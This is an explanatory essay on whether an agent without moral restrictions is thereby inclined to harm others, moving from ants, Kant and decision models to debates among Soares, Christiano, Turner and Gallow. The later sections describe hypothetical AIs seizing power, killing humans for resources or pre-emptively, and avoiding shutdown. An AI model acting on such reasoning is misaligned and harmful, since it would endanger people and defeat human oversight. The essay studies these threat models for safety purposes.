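# Whether having no moral restriction on harming others is the same as being inclined to harm them

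## The question and the distinctions it needs

Moral philosophers have long asked whether having no moral objection to harming others is the same as wanting to harm them. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the question again, most often illustrating it with an anthill.

A builder levels an anthill because it lies on the route of his road. He does not hate ants, but he has no rule against killing them. If the anthill had been ten metres to the left, he would have driven past it. Another man walks across a field to stamp on an anthill that is in nobody's way, and he kills the colony just as the builder did.

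The journalist Kara Swisher recalled Elon Musk telling her a version of this story, in which you do not kick over an anthill "unless you're kind of a jerk", but you roll over it when you are making a highway. She recounted it on a New York Times podcast, which Tony, a blogger at the City University of New York, partly transcribed in *Elon Musk Podcast*. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, from 2015, the physicist asks his interviewer whether he would stomp on an ant "just for kicks". The interviewer says no. Tegmark then asks him to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant with an anthill in the flood zone. Stephen Hawking used the same example that year in answers to the public, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, and told his questioner that they were probably not "an evil ant-hater".

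As these men tell it, the story doesn't settle whether the builder has any moral feeling about ants. Most people who decline to stamp on ants have at least a trace of such feeling, and "jerk" is already a mild moral reproach. To serve as a test case, the builder must have no rule against harming ants, no squeamishness and no fondness for insects. He steps around an anthill only when that is less trouble.

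### Agents with and without concern

The builder lacks a *moral restriction*, meaning a moral rule, reason or feeling that counts against harming others and that the agent acts on. The definition includes acting on it because a person can know a rule perfectly well and remain unmoved by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational person who seemingly makes moral judgments "while remaining utterly indifferent". This report uses *amoralist* for anyone whom moral considerations leave unmoved, whether or not they understand them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, rely on the same distinction between knowing and caring in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that lecturing a serial killer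 on ethics does no good if neither morality nor empathy moves him. Someone who would pay for a short detour to spare the ants, but not for a long one, does have a moral restriction, though a weak one.

An *indifferent agent* gives the lives of others no weight, for or against. A *hostile agent* counts others' survival or welfare as a loss. A *hostile inclination* is a motive to harm another as an end in itself. A hostile agent has this motive as a lasting trait, but an otherwise kind person can briefly have it towards a rival.

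Economists have a compact way of writing this down. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, supposed that players in laboratory games care about their own payoff and also about their opponent's. In the simplest form of the model,

total value = own payoff + *w* × the other's payoff,

where *w* lies between −1 and 1. Levine called a player with a positive number altruistic, a player at zero selfish and a player with a negative number spiteful. In what follows, *weight* means the number *w* by which an agent values another's survival: positive for concern, zero for indifference, negative for hostility.

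Levine allowed negative weights to account for behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often refuse ungenerous offers. Someone who turns down $3 because the proposer would keep $7 behaves as if 3 + 7*w* were below zero, where *w* is the weight they give the proposer's payoff. That requires *w* to be less than about −0.43. However, fixed weights did not fit the experiments. If responders were as spiteful as their refusals implied, then proposers, who came from the same population, should have demanded more than they did. Levine got a better fit by letting each player's weight depend on their beliefs about the other, so that a fairly kind person could turn mean towards someone who seemed spiteful. Because an agent's weight can differ from one person to another, a description of an agent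 as hostile should say towards whom.

The model also says nothing about why anyone has the weight they have, a question Levine expressly set aside.

### Two senses of "tendency"

People who ask whether an agent without morals has a tendency to harm others may mean a hostile inclination, as defined above. They may instead mean a *conditional tendency*, which is a reliable pattern of doing harm in certain circumstances, whatever the motive.

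Philosophers have studied conditional tendencies mostly in objects. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in C. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if it is never struck, and it doesn't want to shatter. Similarly, an observer could predict with complete confidence that the builder will flatten any anthill on his route. But killing ants is not one of his aims, so he has the conditional tendency without the hostile inclination.

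Conversely, a man may long to hurt his neighbour but never do it because he is frail or afraid of the police. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought this was common. Hassan (2025) reports in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* that Schopenhauer believed weakness, fear of reprisal and lack of opportunity keep a good deal of malice from showing.

Does such a man still have a tendency to do harm, in the conditional sense? Philosophers have debated the same puzzle using the example of a glass that survives a blow because it is wrapped in packing material. Some hold that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck, and that the packing merely masks the disposition. Others, Sungho Choi among them, reply that it is now disposed only to break when struck *without* the packing. Likewise, a claim about a person's conditional tendency means little until the speaker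 names the circumstances. "He would kill for money" and "he would kill for money if nobody were watching" may describe different people, or the second may describe the same person more exactly.

### Four kinds of harm

The motive behind a harm shows in the part that the harm plays in the agent's plan. Four cases need separate names.

*Harm as a by-product* results from pursuing another goal but does not help achieve it. For example, a farmer ploughs a field and crushes the mice that nest there, but he could have ploughed it just as well if every mouse had escaped.

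*Harm as a means* is harm that helps the agent reach another goal. An angler who kills a trout for supper wants it dead only so that he can eat it, and a fillet from the shop would have done as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard pair of wartime examples. One bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Another bombs the civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The number of dead may be identical, but only the second pilot's mission would have failed if the civilians had all been in shelters. Using harm as a means does not require ill will. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life may regret the loss as much as anybody.

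*Pre-emptive harm* removes a possible threat before it acts, as when a householder poisons the wasps' nest under the eaves in May, before the wasps have stung anyone. Strictly, this also uses harm as a means, but the victim plays a different role. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whom *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) quotes, separated harm that profits from the victim's presence from harm that aims "to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents". The angler benefits from there being trout, whereas the householder would be happiest if there had never been any wasps. Quinn's second category includes more than threats, since a stranger who blocks a fire exit is an obstacle but may be no danger to anyone. Pre-emptive harm is the part of that category in which the agent fears what the victim might do later.

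*Harm for its own sake* is what a hostile inclination aims at. A boy pulls the wings off a fly because he likes to see it struggle. No substitute would satisfy him in the way that a shop-bought fillet would satisfy the angler. Schopenhauer drew his line between egoism and malice at this point, and gave each a maxim, which Hassan quotes. The extreme egoist's is "Help no one; rather harm everyone if it brings you advantage". The malicious person's is "Harm everyone to the extent that you can". Hassan illustrates the two with the robbers in the film *Reservoir Dogs*. Mr. Pink does not want to kill anybody, but will remove whoever stands between him and the door. Mr. Blonde tortures a captured policeman, tells him that he is not after information, and enjoys himself. (Schopenhauer's egoist is one sort of indifferent agent. An indifferent agent need not be selfish, and might flatten anthills for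 the sake of a hospital.)

A sceptic may object that the boy and Mr. Blonde want their own pleasure, so harm is only a means for them too. Hassan answers with an argument that goes back to the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler, who was writing about kindness. Helping a friend pleases me only because I already care how the friend fares. Likewise, another creature's pain can please the boy only if he already wants the creature to suffer, so his pleasure comes from getting the harm he wanted.

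Levelling the anthill is plainly part of the builder's plan, but it is harder to say whether killing the ants is too. The road would have been just as good if the ants had all left an hour earlier, which makes their death a side effect. But flattening an occupied nest and killing its occupants are so nearly one act that separating them can seem artificial. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. A further difficulty is that, in experiments by Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. A person who already thinks badly of the builder may therefore see an intention to kill where someone else sees a side effect.

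### Three questions inside "the same"

Anyone who says that the builder and the ant-stamper are the same, or that they are different, is answering up to three questions at once.

One question, about motive, is whether anything about the ants' deaths attracts either man. Another, about behaviour, is whether the two men do the same things across the range of situations they are likely to meet. Suppose that the straight route saves the builder an amount *b*, and that levelling the anthill harms the ants by an amount *h*. A builder who gives that harm a weight *w* goes straight on whenever *b* is greater than *w* × *h*. If the weight is zero, any saving is enough. If it is negative, he also levels anthills when he saves nothing, and will even go somewhat out of his way to do it. The indifferent builder and the hostile one therefore act alike where the straight route always saves money, but differ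 where anthills lie slightly off the route, because only the hostile builder will make a detour to level them.

The remaining question is about blame. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) observed that if someone steps on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of "contemptuous disregard" or a wish to injure, but the injured person will resent only the disregard or the malevolence. Strawson contrasted both attitudes with the accident and did not rank them, whereas Schopenhauer judged malice morally worse than egoism.

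A person's answers to these questions need not match. Someone might hold that the two men differ completely in motive, that on a crowded enough building site they will do the same things, and that they are equally to blame because each treated living creatures as nothing. Someone else might agree about the motive but think that the stamper is a much worse man and that the builder, with his bulldozer and forty kilometres of road, is more dangerous to the ants. Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor, made a similar claim about danger to human beings. WBUR (2014) reports that he said "The opposite of love is not hate, it is indifference" and that he thought indifference now threatens humankind even more than hatred does. He was comparing dangers, with bystanders who let atrocities happen in mind, so his claim leaves open whether the bystander is as guilty as the killer.

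The dispute goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who disagreed about whether people with no laws over them would attack one another. Much of their disagreement was over what a person without moral rules would have reason to do. The present-day dispute is about machines. Hawking said that the real risk from AI "isn't malice but competence", and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent machine with no concern for people would kill them while pursuing something else. In the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that perfect indifference was the case to worry about. He argued that sparing humanity would take a very powerful AI so little effort that even a tiny preference for human survival, or for human death, would affect the outcome more than the side effects of gathering resources.

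## Why the lack of a prohibition is not itself a motive

The builder has no rule against killing ants, but that alone does not show that he will kill them. Concluding that he will requires further information, and concluding that he is inclined to requires slightly more.

### The logic of permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Let *h* stand for "the builder levels the anthill", ¬ for "not" and O for "it is obligatory that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional definitions, which we can use to write in these symbols whether levelling the anthill is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

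| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The rules require levelling | O*h* |
| The rules forbid levelling | O¬*h* |
| The rules do not forbid levelling, so it is permissible | ¬O¬*h* |
| The rules neither require nor forbid levelling, so it is optional | ¬O*h* and ¬O¬*h* |

An act can be permitted without being required. If there are no rules about anthills, a builder may level a nest or drive round it, and has no obligation to do either. Similarly, a world in which "everything is permitted" would also permit kindness, which people who dread such a world sometimes forget.

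Nothing in the table entails *h* either, where *h* means that the builder actually levels the nest. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but people break their obligations, so O*h* does not imply *h*. They also do forbidden things, so *h* does not imply that *h* was permissible. Even a duty to level the nest would not guarantee that the builder levels it, so the absence of a duty to spare it does not guarantee it either.

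Writers have regularly called optional acts "a matter of indifference", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a mistake. Suppose you borrow a friend's car and buy her dinner when you return it. The dinner is optional, but it is also generous, and you may care a good deal about it. An act is optional if the rules neither require nor forbid it, but whether you are indifferent to it depends on what you care about.

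The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, the central early figure in modern deontic logic, at first treated permission as merely the absence of a prohibition. He later decided that this was a serious error. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he pointed out that there will always be acts a lawgiver has never considered, because people keep inventing new ones. Von Wright called an act *weakly* permitted if the lawgiver does not forbid it. It is *strongly* permitted if the lawgiver's norms also cover it, which roughly means that he has considered the act and decided to allow it. In von Wright's view, a merely weak permission is not a norm.

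The builder has only a weak permission to harm ants. Nobody has told him that he may, and he has never considered the question.

A positive licence would not give the builder a motive either. Von Wright distinguished several grades of strong permission. If the county council issues a permit to clear nests from the route, this is at least a *toleration*, meaning that the council will not interfere, whatever the builder does. If the council also forbids protesters to block his bulldozer, he has what von Wright called a *right*. If it orders the highways department to lend him a bulldozer, he has a *claim*. All these duties fall on other people. Von Wright was even prepared to treat toleration as a kind of promise, in which case it binds the council that makes it. A builder who has the permit, the right and the claim but has lost interest in the road is still free to abandon the work.

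Philosophers still disagree about whether permission is an independent category. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) returns to von Wright's worry that it may not be, since logicians can define it in terms of obligation. On either view, a norm that allows the builder both to level the nest and to leave it alone cannot direct him to level it. Von Wright also noted that rules can permit both doing a thing and not doing it without contradiction, but cannot forbid both, since the builder has to do one or the other. Two prohibitions can clash because each requires something of him, while permissions require nothing.

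In practice, a licence often changes what people do. It can remove the fear of punishment that was holding back people who already wanted to act. It can also lead people to think that acting would please someone in authority, which gives them a new motive.

### The brake and the slope

According to a view associated with the philosopher David Hume, an action requires a desire as well as a belief. Someone who believes the pub is open won't go unless they want a drink, company or something else there. Likewise, someone who believes that nothing forbids killing ants won't kill them unless they have a desire that killing them would satisfy.

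In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". The man he describes has an ordinary wish to avoid a scratch and no competing desire, and the destruction itself does not attract him. Hume added that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. Without any desires, reason would not lead anyone to either choice.

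Many philosophers reject Hume's view that a moral belief can move a person only with the help of a separate desire. But the beliefs they think can motivate by themselves are beliefs that there is a reason to do something. A person who thinks there is no reason against killing ants need not think there is a reason to kill them, so it makes little difference here whether Hume was right.

A moral restriction on harming others is like a parked car's handbrake, and whatever the agent wants that harming others would bring is like the slope of the road. If you release the brake on a hill, the car rolls, but on a level road it stays where it is. The brake only opposes gravity's downhill pull, which is just as strong when the brake is on. Likewise, the lack of a moral restriction doesn't give an agent a motive to harm others.

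People who could be harmed may find this distinction pedantic, because almost every agent has some motive that could lead it to harm others. People want money, land and a quiet life, and other people are often in the way. When an agent already has such a motive, removing the moral restriction is enough to lead to harm. It is then correct to name the missing restriction as the cause, just as investigators name brake failure rather than gravity when a car rolls down a hill and crashes.

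This objection compares an agent without moral restrictions to a car on a hill with its brake released. It gives good grounds for saying that such an agent would tend to harm others when harming them is useful, but it does not show that the agent is hostile to them. If a pedestrian steps out of a runaway car's path, the car keeps rolling down the slope, whereas a driver who wanted to hit him would turn the wheel. Releasing the brake could send the car through a market or into an empty field, depending on the direction and steepness of the slope, which correspond to the agent's goals and surroundings.

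In some agents, though, the motive that the restriction held back may be malice. A man may have wanted for years to hurt his neighbour, and only his conscience has stopped him. If he loses his conscience, he will attack the neighbour even if he gains nothing else by it. An onlooker who knows only that a restriction disappeared and that harm followed cannot tell whether the motive was greed or hatred.

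### Kant's zero and minus

Immanuel Kant argued that a lack of goodness in human beings is always more than an absence. If he was right, there might seem to be no distinction, at least in people, between indifference and hostility.

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant asks whether human beings are by nature good, evil or something in between. In a footnote near the start of Part One, he distinguishes two sources of what is not good. If the good equals *a*, what is not good can result either from "a mere absence of a basis for good", which equals 0, or from a positive basis for the opposite, which equals −*a* (Philip McPherson Rudisill's translation, *Religion Within The Bounds Of Sheer Reason*, 2013). Kant compares this to pleasure (*a*), pain (−*a*) and feeling neither (0).

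Kant then asks which of the two applies to us. He says that if the moral law were not an incentive for us, our failure to be good would be a zero, which he writes as *a* × 0. "But now there is an incentive in us = *a*." So when someone's choice fails to agree with the moral law, "a contrary striving", −*a*, must have worked against that incentive. There is therefore no midpoint between a good disposition and an evil one.

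In his plain-English version of the book, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (2013), Jonathan Bennett cut this footnote to a short summary and called its details obscure. The parked car makes it easier to follow if the moral law now takes the place of gravity. A car standing still on a level road needs no explanation, but if it stands still on a hill, something must be holding it. Kant believed that the moral law pulls on every human being, so anyone who does not move with it must be resisting.

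In the main text, Kant explains this resistance. He thought an incentive can move a free being only if that being adopts it into a *maxim*, a general rule for its own conduct. The moral law is itself an incentive, so a person who faces a moral choice and does not act on the law must have adopted a maxim that lets some other incentive override it. Since the person adopted that maxim freely, Kant concludes that their disposition is bad and could not be neutral.

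The incentive that leads people to violate the moral law is normally self-love. Timmons, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Badass*, describes evil in Kant's sense as a tendency to allow at least occasional violations of the moral law for the sake of self-love. He also notes that Kant thought no human being could have a "diabolical will", one that does evil for evil's sake. A shopkeeper who short-changes his customers because he likes money is therefore already at −*a*. Yet he may have no wish to see them poorer and be just as happy to find the money in the street, so he could be at exactly zero on Levine's scale of altruism and spite. A negative weight on that scale means opposition to somebody's welfare, whereas Kant's minus means opposition to the moral law. Even if Kant's argument succeeds, then, it does not show that everyone who lacks goodness is hostile.

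The philosopher Claudia Card, whom Timmons quotes, complained that Kant rules out the common-sense view that some people lack basic commitments. Another critic, Todd Calder, contrasted someone who tortures for sadistic pleasure with someone who tells the truth only to gain a good reputation. It seems natural to say that the torturer has an evil will and the truth-teller merely lacks a good one, but for Kant both wills are equally evil.

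Timmons tries to defend Kant by narrowing his claim. On his reading, Kant rules out a midpoint between a good will and an evil one only for the timeless choice of character that Kant supposed lay behind all experience. The people we actually meet can have what Timmons calls a "mere lack of good will", which falls between the two. Kant gives this reading some support in a later footnote, where he says that a human being cannot be indifferent between virtue and vice by the standard of pure reason, but can be if we judge people as experience shows them to us.

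Kant's argument depends on the premise that the moral law already moves the person. In his own algebra, a being that the law has never moved counts as zero. He describes such a being when he says that reason alone does not guarantee any awareness of morality. A supremely rational creature, he says, might calculate how best to satisfy its desires without ever imagining that there could be a moral law. If this creature harms others, it is not overcoming any moral incentive, because it has none. Kant had made a similar point thirty years earlier, in an essay on negative magnitudes, where he wrote that an animal's lack of virtue is not a vice because the animal has not gone against any inner law.

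A creature with no moral motive may still do a great deal of damage, because it has desires and nothing in Kant's argument implies that they are harmless. But its lack of a moral motive is no evidence that it has a motive to oppose morality. Inferring "opposed to the good" from "not good" requires Kant's premise that the moral law moves the being in question. Anyone who applies the inference to an animal, or to any other being, must first show that this premise holds for it.

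Medieval philosophers, following Aristotle, drew a different distinction, between an *absence* and a *privation*. A stone and a blind man both lack sight, but only the man's lack is a privation, because humans ought to have sight. Thomas Aquinas and others used this idea to explain evil as the lack of a good that ought to be present, not as a thing in its own right.

On this way of thinking, a bulldozer's lack of concern for ants is an absence, while a father who feels nothing for his child suffers from a privation, because he lacks something he should have. But he may wish the child no harm, so his privation need not involve Kant's −*a*, which requires a force that works against another. An amoralist may also be defective, and the defect may affect how we should judge him, but it is not a desire to hurt people.

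### A model of the choice

A small model shows how the missing restriction and the motive fit together. Suppose that an agent can either destroy another being or leave it alone. Destroying it brings a gain *g* and costs *c*, so it is worth *g* − *c* to the agent. Leaving it alone brings no gain and costs nothing, but the other survives, which the agent values at *w*. The agent therefore destroys the other when

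*g* − *c* > *w*.

This is the earlier rule for the builder, with his saving split into a gain and a cost and the harm to the victim set at one unit. Levine kept his weights between −1 and 1, but here *w* can be any number. An agent with a weight of −5 would accept a loss of up to 5 units to have the other destroyed.

The table gives the choices of four agents in four situations.

| Weight *w* | *g* = 10, *c* = 2 | *g* = 0.0005, *c* = 0 | *g* = 0, *c* = 0 | *g* = 0, *c* = 3 |
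|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | destroys | spares | spares | spares |
| 0.001 | destroys | spares | spares | spares |
| 0 | destroys | destroys | spares (a tie) | spares |
| −5 | destroys | destroys | destroys | destroys |

When destruction brings a net gain of 8, all four agents choose it, including the one that cares most about the other. An observer who saw only this case would learn almost nothing about their motives. When the gain shrinks to 0.0005, the two agents with some concern hold back, while the indifferent and hostile agents still choose destruction. Those two act differently only when there is nothing to gain. The hostile agent destroys the other anyway, and will even give up 3 units to do it, because it values the destruction at 5. Experimenters test for spite in the same way, by letting people pay to reduce someone else's money.

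When gain and cost are both zero, the indifferent agent has no reason either to destroy the other or to spare it. Under the inequality, the other survives only because 0 is not greater than 0. An agent that settled such ties by tossing a coin would destroy the other half the time without any ill will. But most acts of destruction take at least a little effort, and with nothing to gain, any effort gives the agent a reason to leave the other alone.

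We can model a prohibition as an extra cost *k*, such as the guilt the agent would feel on breaking it. The agent then destroys the other when *g* − *c* − *k* > *w*. If *k* is 100, none of the four agents destroys anything in any of the four situations. Removing the prohibition sets *k* back to 0 and restores the choices in the table, but it adds nothing to *g*. The indifferent agent now destroys the other when it stands to gain 10 at a cost of 2, but it still does nothing when there is no gain. The hostile agent destroys the other in every situation because it already had a motive to do so.

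So far the agents have had only two options, which makes the indifferent agent look more like the hostile one than it is. In the earlier situation, destroying the other gains an agent 10 and loses it 2. If there is also a detour that brings the same gain, loses the agent only 0.1 and leaves the other alive, that detour is worth 10 − 0.1 + *w*, or 9.9 + *w*. The indifferent agent takes the detour, because it is worth 9.9 to that agent and destruction is worth 8. The hostile agent still destroys the other, because the detour is worth only 4.9 to it. The two agents with some concern also take the detour, although both were ready to destroy the other without one.

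The indifferent agent takes the detour only because it loses little by doing so. If it lost 2.1 by taking the detour, 0.1 more than by destroying the other, the detour would be worth 7.9 to it, and it would go back to destroying the other. The agent with a weight of 0.001 would do the same. Only the agent with a weight of 1 would still take the detour.

Some hostile agents also take the small detour. An agent with a weight of −1 values it at 8.9, which is still more than 8, so it spares a being it would have liked to see die. With these numbers, hostility changes the choice only when the weight is below −1.9. A mildly hostile agent can therefore look indifferent whenever sparing others saves it enough trouble.

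Sometimes an agent can get what it wants only by killing. If the shops are shut and an angler needs a trout for supper, he will kill the fish whether he hates trout or is indifferent to them.

In the model, an agent that gives others a positive weight leaves them alone as long as its net gain from destroying them is no greater than that weight. The smaller the weight, the smaller the gain needed for the agent to destroy them. At a weight of zero, which is exact indifference, any net gain is enough, even a millionth of a unit. Paul Christiano's point about tiny preferences in a very powerful AI rests on this arithmetic.

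But such tiny preferences change the outcome only when the stakes are also tiny. In the first column of the table, the net gain is 8, so raising the weight from 0 to 0.001 would not save anyone.

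## Harm for the sake of resources

An indifferent agent will destroy others for any net gain, so how much harm it does depends on how often it would gain by destroying them. Some writers on AI think a sufficiently powerful machine would almost always gain, because people, and the land and sunlight they depend on, are useful for nearly any purpose.

### "Made of atoms"

Yudkowsky gave this idea its best-known form in 2008, when he wrote that an AI need not hate or love you, but that you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

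The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky used it in a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that if the machine leaves you alive, it gives up the paperclips it could have made out of you. The machine treats people as a resource, and an equal weight of scrap iron would be at least as useful to it. Caplan agreed with this part of the argument but did not share Yudkowsky's alarm. He doubted that AI would become powerful quickly, and he expected dangerous machines mainly from governments that wanted them to be dangerous.

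Nobody is likely to want endless paperclips, so the argument has to cover other goals too. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with very different goals will pursue certain things because those things help with almost any goal. This thesis is called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who criticises the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. With more matter it could build more computers and calculate more digits, so it has a reason to gather matter without limit. Bostrom remarked that human beings might be a threat to such a machine and would certainly be a physical resource.

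*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), discusses a clear example of an indifferent agent, an AI that wants only to win games of Go. The philosophers Müller and Cannon had argued that a superintelligent Go player would also reflect on ethics and see that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that the AI could consider this as well as any of us, but would still measure utility in games won. Killing all humans would therefore have zero utility if it left the number of wins unchanged, but the AI would have a reason to do it if it led to more wins. Häggström leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths.

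### Soares's argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI like this would destroy all life on Earth if more resources would serve its goals.

Soares begins with the energy stored in living things. Animals eat plants and each other to get it, and a machine could burn living things as fuel. He recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That is not much, but an early boost would let the AI think faster or launch its space probes sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts earlier can reach more of them.

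The AI might also kill people without using their bodies. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze, and people would die as a by-product of the AI collecting sunlight.

The Earth holds a minute share of the energy available in the solar system, but Soares argues that this is no reason to expect an AI to leave us alone and mine asteroids instead. An AI that can take both the sun and the biosphere does not have to choose between them. In his view, the biosphere is worth taking if it contains more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Similarly, an oil company with an enormous field in one country will still drill a small one elsewhere if the oil is worth more than the drilling costs.

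The reply assumes that collecting the smaller prize doesn't delay anything the AI wants more. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or repurpose your atoms would delay the milk. Even the AI that calculates π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations. Soares's argument is strongest when the goal is open-ended and the machine can do many things at once.

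Soares's other argument is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could rival the AI even if humanity alone might not. The AI could watch everyone for ever and stop each attempt, or it could make everything it owns able to withstand whatever people might build next. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier. The AI would then have a reason to kill people pre-emptively, even if their atoms were worthless.

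Both arguments show only what an AI would do if it were completely indifferent to people and other sentient life, not that AI will in fact kill everyone. Soares added an opening note to say so after several commenters took him to be claiming more. An AI would spare people if it enjoyed having them around, as some people enjoy having horses around. Soares also believes that we do not know how to make an AI care about us even slightly, and that doing so is almost as hard as giving it good values altogether, but he refers readers elsewhere for his reasons.

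### What killing everyone would be worth

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have put numbers on the gain. He guessed that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

Most of that gain comes from speed. An AI that built factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a great many people as a side effect. Christiano thought this was more likely and more important than a Dyson sphere. He guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down by about a month rather than a year. A month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error even compared with that delay.

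He thought a very powerful AI would have little to fear from rivals either. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against people and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. Another commenter added that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human.

Because sparing humans would take such a tiny share of an AI's resources, its need for resources would decide whether it harmed them only if the weight it gave their welfare were almost exactly zero. Christiano doubted that many AIs would be so close to indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist and treating fictional characters well. He expected an AI's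 preferences to be messy too, and saw many ways it might come to care a little, for better or worse, about the civilisation that made it. He still thought that an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but mostly for reasons other than the need for resources.

He thought war between powerful AIs was the most likely cause. An AI that develops a few days faster hardly changes the total supply of resources, but it may end up with a much larger share. If an AI would lose one hundredth of all resources to a faster rival by sparing humanity, a tiny amount of concern for humans would no longer be enough to protect them.

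Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats meant to make humans back down or because they have no other reliable way to keep humans from stopping them. Finally, an AI might want something besides resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or "just not like humans very much". Christiano thought an AI that cared nothing for people might kill them for their resources, but that this was less likely than any of the other three.

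Most of the causes on this list don't require an AI to be hostile or completely indifferent to people. An AI fighting for its survival might be mildly fond of people and kill them anyway, as armies have often killed civilians they had nothing against.

Soares replied that he did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought one AI could easily gain a decisive lead. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* human beings, but this did not reassure him. People who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. Similarly, an AI that was fond of humanity might replace us with an improved copy, which Soares counts as killing us. Its fondness would protect us only if it were for the people who actually exist.

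Another commenter suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would have no drive to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already exist. This respect is more like an ordinary moral restriction than like fondness.

By the end of the exchange, Soares and Christiano disagreed mainly about what AIs will want and how many of them will be fighting for control. Soares took Christiano to accept that an utterly indifferent AI would kill us, and Christiano's figures do imply that it would gain a tiny amount by doing so. None of these figures comes from a measurement. One participant first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a hostile or indifferent AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after seizing power, and later cut that estimate to about 20 per cent.

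### Whether most goals favour power

Soares assumed that more resources would serve the AI's goals. Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to show mathematically that something similar holds for most goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). The philosopher David Thorstad explains and criticises their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The agent moves among a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a building, and receives a reward in each. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step. The power that an agent has in a state *s* is

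power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [best total reward obtainable from *s* − reward for being in *s* now].

The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Roughly, an agent has power if it is well placed to get what it wants, whatever that is.

Turner and his colleagues shuffle the rewards among the states to find out what "most" goals favour. Suppose that an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and being off earns the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, the agent would prefer to switch itself off in only one case out of a hundred.

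Turner and his colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another, at least as many shufflings favour the state with more options as favour the other. Their paper also suggests, but does not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and he extended the results to many agents that do not choose optimally. He later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

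Gallow's work shows that having more options is different from being rich or safe. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns her desires at random. Given any two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. However, he finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and, other things being equal, towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose somebody offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait.

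Suppose that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, the bias makes her more likely to play. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, technology or resources, and concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

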